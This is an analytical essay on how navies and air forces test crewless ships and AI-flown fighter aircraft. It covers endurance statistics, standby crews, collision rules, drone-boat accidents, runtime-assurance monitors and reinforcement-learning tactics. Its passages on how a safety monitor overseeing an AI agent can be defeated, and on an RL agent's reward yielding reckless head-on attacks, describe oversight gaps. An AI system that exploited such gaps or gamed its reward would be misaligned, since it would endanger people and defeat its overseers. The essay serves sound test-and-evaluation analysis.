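A crewless ship may stay at sea for months, whereas a drone that hunts radars may fly for a few hours. Most of what goes wrong in those months has nothing to do with tactics. Pumps leak, filters clog and salt builds up on camera lenses. On crewed ships, sailors deal with these problems so routinely that nobody thinks of them as failures. A navy has to show that a crewless ship will still be working when it reaches its operating area before it can ask whether the ship's new tactic needs a new test.

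Steering is a small part of a crew's work, and autopilots took over much of it long ago. The rest must be done by machinery or by people elsewhere, or be dropped, and testers need evidence about each part.

| What a crew does | What might replace it | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Maintains and repairs machinery | Parts that last the whole voyage; spare machines that start by themselves | Run for the full period with no maintenance, and disable one machine on the way |
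| Keeps a lookout | Radar, cameras, microphones and software to interpret them | Approach in small, unlit and stationary boats, with the radar on and off |
| Fights fires and floods | Detectors, extinguishing gas, automatic pumps and valves | Light a fire in a copy of the engine room |
| Handles ropes and hoses | Automatic gear, or people on another ship | Dock and refuel in a swell |
| Improvises | Fallback modes and a distant supervisor | Introduce faults that the designers do not know about in advance |

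Some tasks are easier with nobody aboard. Carbon dioxide puts out an engine-room fire but suffocates anyone inside, so the crew of an ordinary ship must account for the engineers before releasing it. A crewless ship can release the gas at once, but it has no sailor to go in afterwards, check for smouldering rags and restart an engine. Improvisation is harder to replace. An engineer who lacks the right gasket can cut one from a sheet of rubber, but a crewless ship can only use the remedies its designers gave it.

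### Thirty days without a mechanic

Congress first set requirements for the engines. In 2020 Defense Daily reported that the Senate's draft defence bill would make the Navy qualify main engines and generators for crewless vessels before buying the vessels. The final National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2021 required the Navy to complete runs of 720 continuous hours, or 30 days, before beginning formal development of its Large Unmanned Surface Vessel. The Navy envisaged a ship of about 1,500 tons that would carry extra missiles for the fleet.

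The engines ran on land for 720 hours, during which nobody could maintain or repair them. To pass, an engine system had to show no fault that would have needed any maintenance during a month on a crewless ship, according to *U.S. Navy Achieves Significant Engine Testing Milestones for Large Unmanned Surface Vessel* (2024), an announcement by NAVSEA, the Navy command that buys ships. NAVSEA reported that an earlier generator test had 100 hours of pre-testing before the run.

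Six industry teams passed, using engines from Caterpillar, Cummins and MTU. The first finished in December 2023 with a 1,550-kilowatt Caterpillar diesel in Virginia. The last tested an MTU engine in Utah between 19 June and 5 September 2024 (NAVSEA, *U.S. Navy Completes Final Testing Milestone for Unmanned Surface Vessel Program*, 2024). Running for 820 hours would fill only 34 of those 78 days. Installing instruments might account for the rest. But if a team is allowed to start again after a breakdown, a run without one is weaker evidence than it seems, so the Navy should publish the number of attempts.

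Engines that never passed the test matter for the same reason. Macey (2023), in *FMD to Test High-Speed Engine for US Navy’s LUSV Platform*, reported that Fairbanks Morse Defense had a contract to run the test on one of its engines. The company is not on the Navy's list of successful teams. It may have dropped out for commercial reasons, but the list does not show how many engines failed.

A month's run is good evidence about wear. An engine burns oil and clogs its filters at a fairly steady rate, so if the oil lasts 30 days once, it will probably last 30 days again under the same load. The run is much weaker evidence about random faults, such as a cracked fuel pipe. If such faults are equally likely in every hour and come on average once in *T* hours, the chance of a clean run is

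*e*^(−720/*T*).

An engine that breaks down every 43 days on average (*T* ≈ 1,039) therefore has an even chance of passing. Testers would need 29 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that an engine has at least a 90% chance of lasting the month, by the same calculation used for the surveillance aircraft under jamming. The Navy announced one run for each configuration. Manufacturers can add long service records, but these come mostly from engines that mechanics maintained.

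An engine in a building in Utah also does not roll, breathe salt air or suck in weed with its cooling water. And a ship needs much more than an engine. Suppose that 40 pieces of equipment must all work for the ship to complete its month, and that each has a 99% chance of doing so independently. The ship's chance is only

0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67.

To reach 90%, each item would need about a 99.74% chance of lasting. Designers can achieve this by fitting items in pairs. If two pumps each have a 95% chance of lasting and fail independently, the chance that at least one lasts is 1 − 0.05² = 99.75%. Pairing helps less when a single cause, such as dirty fuel, can stop both engines.

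Congress later considered a broader requirement in a draft of the fiscal 2026 defence act. The draft would have allowed contracts for medium and large crewless vessels only if the contracts required an operational demonstration of at least 720 continuous hours without repair or maintenance. Defense-Aerospace's *Congress Wants Navy Drone Ships Built With No Crew Option* describes the provision and notes that earlier vessels had fouled sensors, fuel system problems and software that needed attention. A test stand on land would reveal little about sensor fouling.

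### When a standby crew keeps the score

The Navy's earlier sea trials, under a programme called Ghost Fleet Overlord, used converted commercial vessels that could sail themselves but had crews aboard in case they were needed. One of the vessels, *Ranger*, test-fired a missile in 2021. The Navy learned a good deal about control links and navigation software from these trials, but they were a poor test of whether the ship needed people.

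A common measure in such trials is the share of time a vessel spends in autonomous mode, but it doesn't show how often or why the crew took over. Suppose, in an invented trial, that a vessel sails for 1,000 hours and spends 98% of them in autonomous mode. The crew might have used the other 20 hours for a single planned passage through a canal, or they might have taken over 40 times for half an hour each, about once every 25 hours. In the second case, a crewless voyage of 720 hours would run into trouble about 29 times, with nobody to help.

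Even the number of takeovers doesn't fully measure how much a ship depends on its crew. If an engineer tightens a leaking joint or a deckhand wipes a lens, the software goes on steering and the log shows uninterrupted autonomy. The count may also include unnecessary takeovers, such as when a nervous captain takes the wheel just as the software was about to turn. Testers should therefore record every job the crew does, however trivial, and use simulation to work out what would have happened if the crew hadn't done it. The same problem arises with safety pilots in AI-flown aircraft.

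Leidos built two vessels for the Navy, *Sea Hunter* and *Seahawk*, to depend less on a crew. It re-engineered *Seahawk*'s mechanical and electrical systems to run for months without maintenance. ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities* reports the company's own totals of more than 200,000 nautical miles (370,000 kilometres) and 14,000 hours of safe autonomous operation by its vessels and software over more than a decade. In 2026 *Sea Hunter* travelled autonomously for more than 2,000 nautical miles from Hawaii to San Diego. This is a substantial record, but the totals do not separate hours with people aboard from hours without them, or count the times somebody had to step in.

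### A ship with no room for people

The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ruled out a standby crew by leaving no room for one on its 55-metre experimental ship *Defiant*, which has no bunks, galley or passageways. With no crew aboard to mask them, mechanical faults at sea should be apparent.

DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*, a log of the trials, records that *Defiant* made its first ocean voyage in September 2025, travelling more than 1,100 nautical miles in five days from Washington State to Port Hueneme in California. The ship then covered another 1,000 miles before reaching Long Beach at the end of the month. It also entered and left harbour by itself several times, and reached nearly 20 knots. The log contains no count of faults or of commands from shore.

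The targets are far more ambitious. An engineer at Serco, which built the ship, told Naval News that the programme aimed for 90% reliability over a year at sea (*Serco, DARPA Launch NOMARS USX-1 Defiant*). If that means a 90% chance of lasting the year without a serious breakdown, the voyages so far provide very little evidence either way. At the pace of the first voyage, 2,100 miles take about nine and a half days. If faults were equally likely every day, even a ship with only a 10% chance of lasting a year would have about a 94% chance of lasting that long.

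DARPA's engineers spent the winter making changes to improve reliability, and in March 2026 the ship was undergoing acceptance trials of its navigation and machinery-control software. Naval Technology reports a contract in May to try a new type of generator on the ship, and in November the boatbuilder Arc announced that it would supply new power management and electrical systems. Seapower's *ARC TO POWER DARPA'S NO MANNING REQUIRED SHIP PROGRAM* (2026) reports that Arc put the ship's endurance at up to 90 days, not a year. The new equipment will let people start the high-voltage system remotely, a job that used to take a technician. This matters because a ship that shuts down safely is still adrift if it needs a technician to restart it. The 2025 voyages will be weaker evidence about the ship once its generators and wiring change, although they will still provide some evidence about its hull.

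Crewless ships change how refuelling is done but do not remove people from it altogether. In a trial off Port Hueneme, a crewed vessel passed a line and a fuel probe to *Defiant*, which had nobody aboard, and pumped water across. DARPA kept the procedure close to the usual one so that tanker crews would have less to learn. Testers now have to check that those crews can cope when nobody on the receiving ship can free a jammed probe or shout a warning.

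The Navy's largest recent order followed short tests. In September 2026, the Navy ordered 30 medium vessels from three companies at an average of $40 million each, as Military Times' *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M* (2026) reported. The long-duration trial required each competing vessel to run for about 26 hours and more than 360 nautical miles with a single command from its control station, according to The Vanguard USA's *Navy to buy 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels for $1.2B*. The Navy had asked for a range of 2,500 miles at 25 knots, which would take 100 hours. A vessel that suffers a disabling fault every 100 hours on average would pass a 26-hour trial 77% of the time but complete the 100-hour voyage only 37% of the time. The trial was a sensible way to reject bad designs quickly, and the Navy had other information about the vessels, but most of the evidence about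 endurance will have to come from the first production vessels.

### Keeping a lookout with nobody on the bridge

The international collision regulations require every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times, by sight, hearing and any other suitable means, to judge the whole situation and the risk of collision. The regulations date from 1972 and were clearly written with a person in mind. It is debatable whether cameras and microphones provide "sight and hearing" in the legal sense, but a navy that wants to rely on them should at least show that they keep a lookout as well as a competent sailor does.

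The steering rules are easier to turn into tests. For example, when two engine-driven vessels cross, the one with the other on its right must keep out of the way, and the second vessel should normally hold its course and speed. Testers can send boats towards the vessel from ahead, from each side and from behind, and measure how far away it detects each boat, whether it turns early enough and in the right direction, and how close it comes. The Navy's 2026 trials covered navigation under the regulations, according to ExecutiveGov's *Navy Awards $1.2B in MUSV Production Agreements to 3 Firms*.

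Some of the regulations depend on judgement. Mariners must take the precautions that ordinary good seamanship requires, and may break the steering rules if that is the only way to avoid immediate danger. Software designed on the assumption that everyone else will obey the rules may pass trials with a test team's boats but perform badly near an inexperienced jet ski rider. Tests should include boats that break the rules, boats that stop suddenly and floating hazards such as half-submerged containers.

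Keeping a lookout is harder at high speed. Suppose a crewless vessel travelling at 25 knots meets a wooden fishing boat coming the other way at 10. They approach each other at 35 knots, or 18 metres a second. If the cameras first recognise the boat at 1,000 metres, the vessel has 56 seconds to identify the danger and get clear. At 15 knots it would have 78 seconds. For the second phase of the competition, the Navy dropped its high-speed requirement to attract more companies. That should make keeping a lookout easier, but good results from a slow vessel will not show that the same cameras are adequate on a fast one.

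The Navy also wants a passive mode in which the vessel keeps operating autonomously with no radio emissions, according to Military Times' *US Navy selects companies for at-sea MUSV prototype testing* (2026). A crewed warship with its radar off still has sailors keeping watch from the bridge, but a crewless vessel has only its passive sensors, and no supervisor ashore can help it tell whether a dim light is a buoy or a yacht. Good collision-avoidance results with the radar on are weak evidence of how the vessel will perform in this mode, so testers need to repeat the encounters with the radar off, at night and in fog.

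Silence also conflicts with the requirement that the vessel monitor its own condition and report it to the control station. While the vessel is silent, nobody will know if a pump is failing. Defense One (2026) reported that in June 2026 members of the House proposed requiring the Navy to certify that the drone boats it buys can work when communications fail or are blocked by the enemy. For long voyages, the certification would be more useful if it covered faults that begin while the boat is silent.

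### Two accidents off California

On 23 June 2025, support boats were towing several self-driving boats out of Channel Islands Harbor for a test under Replicator, a Pentagon programme to field thousands of drones quickly. The self-driving boats had their engines in neutral and were supposed to stay out of autonomous mode until they were well out to sea, but one switched into it while still under tow. The journalist Katrina Manson describes the incident in the book *Project Maven*, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026).

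In that mode the software had to keep the drone boat 80 metres from all other objects. The rule is reasonable in open water, but a boat on a shorter towline cannot keep that distance from the boat towing it. The drone sped up and slowed down, swung from side to side in front of the towboat, and capsized it. The towboat's captain, who could not control the drone, went into the water. The drone then turned and headed back towards the capsized boat, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain steered between them while a third towboat picked up the man in the water. The incident lasted three minutes, and he was not seriously injured.

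In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, Navy spokespeople said the drone had received an "inadvertent command" that started its engine. According to Manson, investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the safety lock on autonomous mode. Human error was still possible from the dock, and nobody was aboard to pull back the throttle.

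The Navy stopped the test early and held a safety stand-down, a pause in which everyone involved reviews procedures. Engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. The button is a better safeguard than more code because it does not depend on the software that went wrong, and the Pentagon's safety standard gives credit for such independent safeguards. Testers should check the remedy by deliberately sending the wrong command while the boat is moored.

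The second accident happened in July, during a Navy test of boats by two rival manufacturers, Saronic and BlackSea. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix its software, another drone boat hit it on the starboard side and went over its deck. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* (2025) describes videos, obtained by the Reuters reporter Jeans, in which the moving boat hit a wave just before the impact and appeared to continue on its course afterwards. A human skipper would have stopped to see whether anyone was hurt. Testers might not think to check whether a crewless boat stops after a collision, since a collision normally ends the test.

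A person with direct knowledge told Jeans that both accidents came from a mix of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. Tests of separate components tend to miss such breakdowns. After the July collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, which supplied the autonomy software for some of the boats. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product, and Manson reports that the company said the operator in the June accident was not its employee. The Navy office that buys crewless vessels also came under review.

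It was lucky that both accidents happened during tests, where other people could respond.

### Working out what the ships are for

The engines were tested for a ship that the Navy no longer plans to buy in that form. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the Navy had separate programmes for large and medium vessels until 2025, then started one competition and replaced it with another in March 2026. Some of the evidence can still apply if the same engines are used in new vessels, but only if their loads, cooling and fuel are similar.

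GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), the public version of a classified audit finished in March 2025, blames changing leaders and priorities for much of the slow progress. Leadership changed again in August 2026, when the Navy dismissed the head of its robotic programmes after eight months. GAO also criticised the Navy for setting all the large vessel's requirements at the start, which kept the design from adapting to new needs. The report found that experiments were helping the Navy refine its concepts of operations, and it favoured repeated rounds of development with feedback from users.

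That approach makes testing harder. In *The Test and Evaluation of Intelligent Autonomous Systems (IAS)*, a 2019 conference paper from the British defence company QinetiQ, Figueiredo, Cook and Biggs warned that if ideas about how to use a system keep changing, there may be no stable baseline to test against. Both points are right. The best compromise is probably to let the concept change but record the conditions of every trial, so that testers can tell which old results still apply.

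Units are already developing the concept as they operate the vessels. The Navy went from four small crewless boats to hundreds during 2025, and has since created a career path for officers who specialise in them. In January 2026 Captain Garrett Miller, whose command prepares the vessels for the fleet, announced three new divisions to operate them and said that fully autonomous vessels required a "completely different mindset" (Fletcher (2026), in *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year*). A new warfighting development centre is to work out tactics and training. It would be well placed to collect reports of new uses, and so to take on the duty of noticing them.

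In the autumn *Seahawk* became the first large crewless vessel to deploy with an aircraft carrier's strike group. The carrier's personnel had operated it during summer exercises near Hawaii, according to The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first*, and a destroyer had practised refuelling it from astern. Crewed ships nearby can send a mechanic across when something breaks. This makes the deployment safer, but it also gives *Seahawk* a standby crew, so the Navy should log every visit if it wants to know how the vessel would do alone. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, has warned against assuming that Ukraine's success with drones will carry over to crossing 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific (Shephard Media's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*).

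*Seahawk*'s role after it arrives is less clear. Leidos delivered it in 2021 as an unarmed vessel, intended mainly to carry surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines, according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time*. The Navy has not disclosed what equipment the ship carries now. Praising the deployment, Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao said, "Imagine having more guns out there." If the Navy does arm it, years of safe sailing will be good evidence about the engines and steering, but not about what happens when a gun jams with a round in the chamber and there is no gunner to clear it.

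## AI-flown fighter aircraft: from a safety pilot aboard to none

The US Air Force, like the Navy with its first crewless ships, began testing AI-flown fighters with people aboard in case something went wrong. It used the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 modified so that experimental software can fly it. The research director of the Air Force's test pilot school, quoted in TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, compared the aircraft to a whole simulator laboratory crammed into an F-16. The drones that the Air Force is now buying to accompany its crewed fighters have no cockpit for a safety pilot.

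### Twenty-one flights in the X-62A

DARPA ran the tests under its Air Combat Evolution programme. One aim was to find out how much pilots could come to trust combat software. DARPA chose dogfighting (close-range combat between aircraft) because it is hard and every fighter pilot understands it. In early December 2022, developers loaded their AI agents, programs that choose the aircraft's movements, into the X-62A and flew it several times over several days (DARPA, *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, 2023). Less than three years earlier, the programme's software had flown only simulated F-16s.

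The X-62A made 21 test flights for the programme between then and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). In that time, the developers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. They reprogrammed the agents almost daily during the three periods of flying. In September 2023 the X-62A fought practice engagements against an F-16 with a human pilot, which Edwards Air Force Base describes as the first dogfights between an AI and a person in real aircraft. The two aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other. DARPA did not disclose who won.

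Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could switch off the AI at any moment. DARPA said the pilots never needed to do so during the dogfights.

This record is weak statistical evidence of safety. If the same software had flown all 21 flights without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about 13% per flight. But the software kept changing, and the final version may have flown only once or twice. Two flights without a failure give a bound of 78%. The team's purpose, however, was to learn how real flight differs from the simulator in which the agents trained, and a few flights can reveal a lot about that.

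### What leaves with the pilot

A safety pilot lets a test team fly software that it does not yet trust. If the software dives too low, the pilot takes over, and the team keeps the aircraft and the recording. The pilot can also report things that no instrument measures, such as a turn that felt too close to the other aircraft even though it broke no limit.

When a safety pilot takes over, testers can't observe what the agent would have done next. Suppose pilots take over in 6 of 200 engagements. Without them, the agent might have crashed in all 6 or in none, so the crash rate could be anything from 0 to 3%. Testers can narrow this range by starting a simulator from the aircraft's exact position and speed at each takeover and letting the agent continue. If the agent crashes in 2 of the 6 simulations, the best estimate for an aircraft with no pilot aboard is 1%, provided that the simulator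 is accurate in near-crash conditions, where its accuracy is hardest to check.

Even a trial with no takeovers is weaker evidence than it seems, because test teams choose gentler conditions when people are aboard, keeping aircraft further apart and higher above the ground. The safety pilot, like the standby crews on the Navy's trial ships, also does jobs that aren't counted as takeovers, such as noticing ice on a wing or answering an air traffic controller.

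Removing the pilot also makes some tests easier. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the Pentagon revise its test safety policies because the failure of an uncrewed aircraft poses a different risk to human life. A team can send an empty aircraft into dives that nobody would approve with two people aboard. But the team may lose the aircraft to the first fault it didn't foresee, along with any data not yet transmitted.

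The X-62A's safety pilots had help from an automatic "safety trip system". AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, credits the system with allowing the team to change an agent and fly it again within hours. Systems of this kind disconnect the experimental software and return control to the safety pilot when the aircraft crosses a preset limit. If there is no safety pilot aboard, engineers have to provide something else that can fly the aircraft out of danger.

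### Runtime assurance and the ground

The usual answer is runtime assurance. The AI agent is the *complex controller*, and it flies the aircraft most of the time. A much simpler program, the *monitor*, tracks the aircraft. A *switching rule* determines when the monitor takes control from the agent, and a *backup manoeuvre* brings the aircraft to safety. The Department of Defense describes the monitor as a deterministic "wrapper" around the software under test. Deterministic means the same inputs always produce the same response, so engineers can check the monitor far more thoroughly than they can check a neural network.

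Avoiding the ground is a good example. Air Force F-16s have carried an automatic system for this since 2014, to save pilots who black out or lose track of their height. In a simplified version, the monitor divides the aircraft's height above the ground, *h*, by its rate of descent, *v*, to get the time to impact:

*T* = *h* / *v*.

Suppose the aircraft flies at 250 metres a second in a dive of about 37 degrees, so it descends at 150 metres a second. At a height of 1,500 metres, *T* is 10 seconds, and the monitor lets the agent carry on.

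To set the threshold, engineers work out how much height the backup manoeuvre needs. The manoeuvre is to roll upright and pull up at 5 g. Detecting the danger and rolling upright take 1.5 seconds, during which the aircraft falls 225 metres. Gravity uses up about 1 g of the pull, which leaves about 4 g, or 40 metres per second squared, to bend the aircraft's path. The path is then part of a circle of radius

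250² / 40 ≈ 1,560 metres.

Levelling out from this dive takes another 1,560 × (1 − cos 37°) ≈ 310 metres, bringing the total to about 535 metres. Adding a margin of 65 metres gives 600 metres, or 4 seconds of descent. The switching rule is therefore to take over when *T* falls to 4 seconds. The monitor should keep control until the aircraft is climbing and well clear. If it gave up control as soon as *T* rose above 4 seconds, the agent might dive again at once, and control would pass back and forth between the two programs.

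The threshold is right only for that dive. At the same speed but an angle of 53 degrees, the aircraft descends at 200 metres a second, so 4 seconds is 800 metres. Rolling upright now takes 300 metres and levelling out about 625, a total of about 925, so the aircraft hits the ground even though the monitor worked as designed. A threshold of 5 seconds would prevent the crash, but in the shallower dive the monitor would then interrupt the agent about 215 metres higher than the recovery requires, possibly just as the agent was about to get a shot. The real F-16 system instead predicts the whole escape path and compares it with a map of the terrain.

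With a monitor in place, the test team has an easier job. Suppose that the agent enters a dangerous dive once in 50 flights, and that the monitor and backup fail in one such dive out of 1,000. If the failures are independent, the aircraft hits the ground once in

50 × 1,000 = 50,000 flights.

Testers could not fly 50,000 times with each new agent to confirm that rate, but they can measure the monitor's failure rate separately by setting an imaginary ground three kilometres above the real one and deliberately diving at it. They would need about 3,000 recoveries without a failure, most of them in simulation, to support the figure of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. The result remains useful when developers replace the agent, unless the new agent gets into kinds of dive that the monitor has not been tested on. This is a large advantage in a programme that rewrites its software every day. However,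 the monitor must be truly independent of the agent. If both read the same faulty altimeter, both may calculate that the aircraft is safe until it crashes.

### Hazards without a safe way out

A monitor protects only against hazards that somebody has specified. The one described above would not help an aircraft running out of fuel at 10,000 metres. Engineers can add monitors for fuel, airspace boundaries, nearby aircraft and the loads on the wings, but these may conflict, for example if the ground monitor triggers a climb just as another aircraft passes overhead. The Department of Defense acknowledges that defining a safety boundary with so many dimensions, and checking it continuously in flight, is a significant challenge. Monitors also use computing power and add code that needs testing.

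Weapons raise a more basic problem, because there may be no safe backup. An aircraft too close to the ground can nearly always climb. Holding fire is the obvious backup when software is about to fire at the wrong target, but it could get a pilot killed if an enemy is about to shoot at the crewed fighter the drone is protecting. After launch, the drone can stop sending guidance updates to a missile, but a missile with its own radar may keep searching for a target.

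A simple monitor can still check that an operator has authorised the shot, that the target is inside the permitted area and that no known friendly aircraft is in the way. To check that the target is hostile, the monitor would have to identify aircraft more reliably than the system it was monitoring. If engineers had a program that could do that, they would already have put it in the main system. Patriot crews had to make the same check in 2003 with little independent information.

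### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are jet-powered drones that will accompany crewed fighters such as the F-35, carry extra sensors and weapons, and take some of the risks that pilots would otherwise face. Of the two competing designs, General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October, according to AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*.

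On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt. General Atomics traced the accident to an error in the autopilot's calculations of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, and resumed flying after safety reviews and software changes (Ryan, *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*). The company's president told Aviation Week that the fault was in a newly designed high-performance autopilot (*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*).

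The accident exposes a weakness in runtime assurance. An autopilot has to fly the backup manoeuvre, and it may fly that badly too if it is using the wrong aircraft weight. An aircraft that has just left the runway also has very little height in which to recover. A pilot aboard might have felt that the controls were wrong and corrected them, or might have died. Testers should examine the ordinary flight software as closely as the AI, because both the AI and the backup manoeuvre depend on it.

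Weapons tests followed in stages. The Air Force first flew the YFQ-44A with dummy missiles to check its handling, then tested the data link to confirm that the aircraft carried out an operator's commands correctly. In July it fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert at a target that existed only in software (DVIDS, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, 2026). The YFQ-42A fired its first missile in November. Unlike the YFQ-44A, it fired from an internal weapons bay, which helps keep its radar signature small (Rogoway, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, 2026).

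Accounts of the July test differ on how much the software did. According to New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch*, the onboard computer sought out the target, locked on and calculated an intercept course, and a person on the ground gave only the order to fire. Anduril claims less for its software. In a statement included in 45eNord.ca's *Le « drone de chasse » YFQ-44A Fury a tiré son premier missile AIM-120* (2026), the company says the software received a target track, an operator told the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired. Anduril's version is more likely to be accurate, since the company had no reason to play down its product. If so, the test is good evidence that the missile leaves the aircraft safely and that the chain of command works, but it provides little evidence about whether the aircraft can find and identify a real opponent.

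Official descriptions of the human role also need careful reading. The Air Force promises that CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that a human operator keeps command and control at all times. In the same announcement, General Dale White said the aircraft could carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Both statements can be true if a person authorises each shot and software carries it out. But who chooses the target depends on how narrow the parameters are. A pilot who specifies one aircraft and the next 30 seconds has made the decision. If the parameters instead cover anything that flies through a certain area in the next hour, the software chooses the target, and the drone would probably count as an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09.

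"At all times" also requires a working data link, which an enemy will try to jam. Testers should cut the link after the order but before the launch, and move an airliner into the simulated line of fire while the link is down.

### Buying the aircraft before choosing its software

The Air Force ordered both aircraft into production in June 2026, four months ahead of schedule and a month before either had fired a missile. It had not yet chosen the main supplier of the software that will fly their missions. Anduril, RTX Collins and Shield AI are competing for that role in two six-month rounds, and the Air Force expects to name a winner by summer 2027, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). Three other companies can win software licences over the next six years. A common, government-owned architecture lets the Air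 Force move software from one aircraft to another.

This arrangement gives the Air Force bargaining power and makes it easier to replace bad software. It also increases the number of combinations to test. Two aircraft and three suppliers make six, not counting software versions. Evidence about one combination should apply in part to another. The way a program chooses between two targets may be much the same in either aircraft, but a turn that suits one may overstress the other or waste its fuel. The Air Force could keep a separate ground-collision monitor for each aircraft and leave it unchanged when the mission software changes, so that at least the evidence about the monitor would remain valid.

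Shield AI's software, Hivemind, flew several CCA in formation on 26 October, and the aircraft also practised tactics against air targets beyond visual range, Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*. The company did not disclose how many aircraft took part or which models, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. Shield AI hopes that the Air Force will eventually fly a mission, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. The X-62A team worked at about that pace, but with a safety pilot aboard the aircraft.

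In June the Air Force spoke of buying more than 150 of the aircraft by the end of the decade. It now plans to have at least 500 by 2032 and about 1,000 in the long run. In early December, two aircraft of each type flew from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first exercise with a large force of other aircraft (Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*).

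### The unit that works out the tactics

The Air Force has assigned an Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada to develop ways to use the aircraft. In April 2026 the unit tested a YFQ-44A at Edwards in California, which the Air Force described as a shift towards earlier, operator-driven experiments that would inform tactics (Defense Daily's *Air Combat Command’s EOU Tests Anduril’s YFQ-44A*). In an older programme, such a unit might have received the aircraft only after engineers had settled most of the design.

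In July the unit took YFQ-44As to Creech Air Force Base, also in Nevada, for several days. Its crews serviced and refuelled the aircraft, loaded them with dummy missiles and launched them again. They also studied how many people and how much equipment the aircraft would need at small, scattered bases, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). Even if an aircraft can fight well from Edwards, it is of limited use in a war if a contractor's whole engineering team is needed to prepare it for its next flight.

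Control of the aircraft is also moving from the ground to the cockpit, at least in trials. In July a person on the ground ordered the missile launch. In October an F-22 pilot commanded a YFQ-44A from the cockpit, giving it broad instructions that its software turned into manoeuvres (ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*). Broad instructions suit a pilot who is too busy to steer a second aircraft, and an Air Force general has warned that pilots controlling CCA risk being overwhelmed by data. But they also leave more to interpretation. If the pilot orders the drone to protect a tanker aircraft and an enemy fighter turns away, a human wingman knows from training and the morning's briefing how far to chase it. The drone's designers have to supply that knowledge, and testers have to try each order in situations where its meaning is unclear.

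The Air Force says that the lessons from Creech will directly influence how it uses the aircraft, but it has apparently not announced any specific change of plan as a result. The trials therefore suggest that the concept of operations is still open, but they are weaker evidence of how it has changed. It would help testers if the unit published, at least within the Department, a short record of what it had planned, what it tried and what it now intends to do differently.

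Operational testers watched the Creech exercise and collected data. Their commander, Brigadier General Jesse Friedel, said that such exercises could supply evidence for fielding decisions "well ahead of the normal process" (MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*). This approach helps because real crews are using the aircraft and the testers learn of a new tactic the day somebody tries it. But a unit running an exercise chooses conditions that help it learn, and may reasonably avoid those in which its own idea would fail. Testers who only observe can't insist on jamming or bad weather, so they should have the right to add a few sorties of their own.

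### Tactics that come out of training

In all these trials, people think of a tactic and the aircraft carries it out. With *reinforcement learning*, the tactic may come from the software. An agent starts with more or less random actions in a simulator and receives a numerical reward when things go well. Over a very large number of attempts, the training process adjusts the agent to maximise its total reward. The designers choose the reward and the simulator's rules, but not the manoeuvres.

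In DARPA's AlphaDogfight trials of August 2020, eight teams entered AI agents in simulated F-16 dogfights with guns only. The winning agent, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot by five fights to none. It relied heavily on head-on gun attacks, flying straight at the opponent and firing in the moments before they passed.

The Air Force forbids such attacks in training because the aircraft could collide. The simulator counted hits at ranges of about 150 to 900 metres. Two aircraft approaching each other at 200 metres a second each would cross that band in less than 2 seconds and collide about 0.4 seconds later. Few people could aim and then turn away in that time. The agent could aim very precisely, and the simulator gave it the opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft would have to estimate from imperfect sensors. The result is therefore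 much better evidence that training can produce unfamiliar tactics than that this tactic would work in the air.

Whether a tactic like this is a mistake or a discovery can depend on a single number in the reward. Suppose that an agent gets 1 point for destroying its opponent and loses *c* points if its own aircraft is destroyed. In an invented example, a head-on attack destroys the opponent 50% of the time and costs the agent's aircraft 30% of the time, while a patient approach from behind has rates of 40% and 10%. The average rewards are

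head-on: 0.5 − 0.3*c*; from behind: 0.4 − 0.1*c*.

Training will favour the head-on attack whenever *c* is less than 0.5. The agent will approach from behind if the designers value the aircraft as highly as the target (*c* = 1), but attack head-on if they treat the aircraft as a cheap drone worth a quarter of the target (*c* = 0.25). Attacking head-on may be sensible for an empty aircraft, but it is a decision about how to fight, and a software engineer may have made it unknowingly and without consulting a commander.

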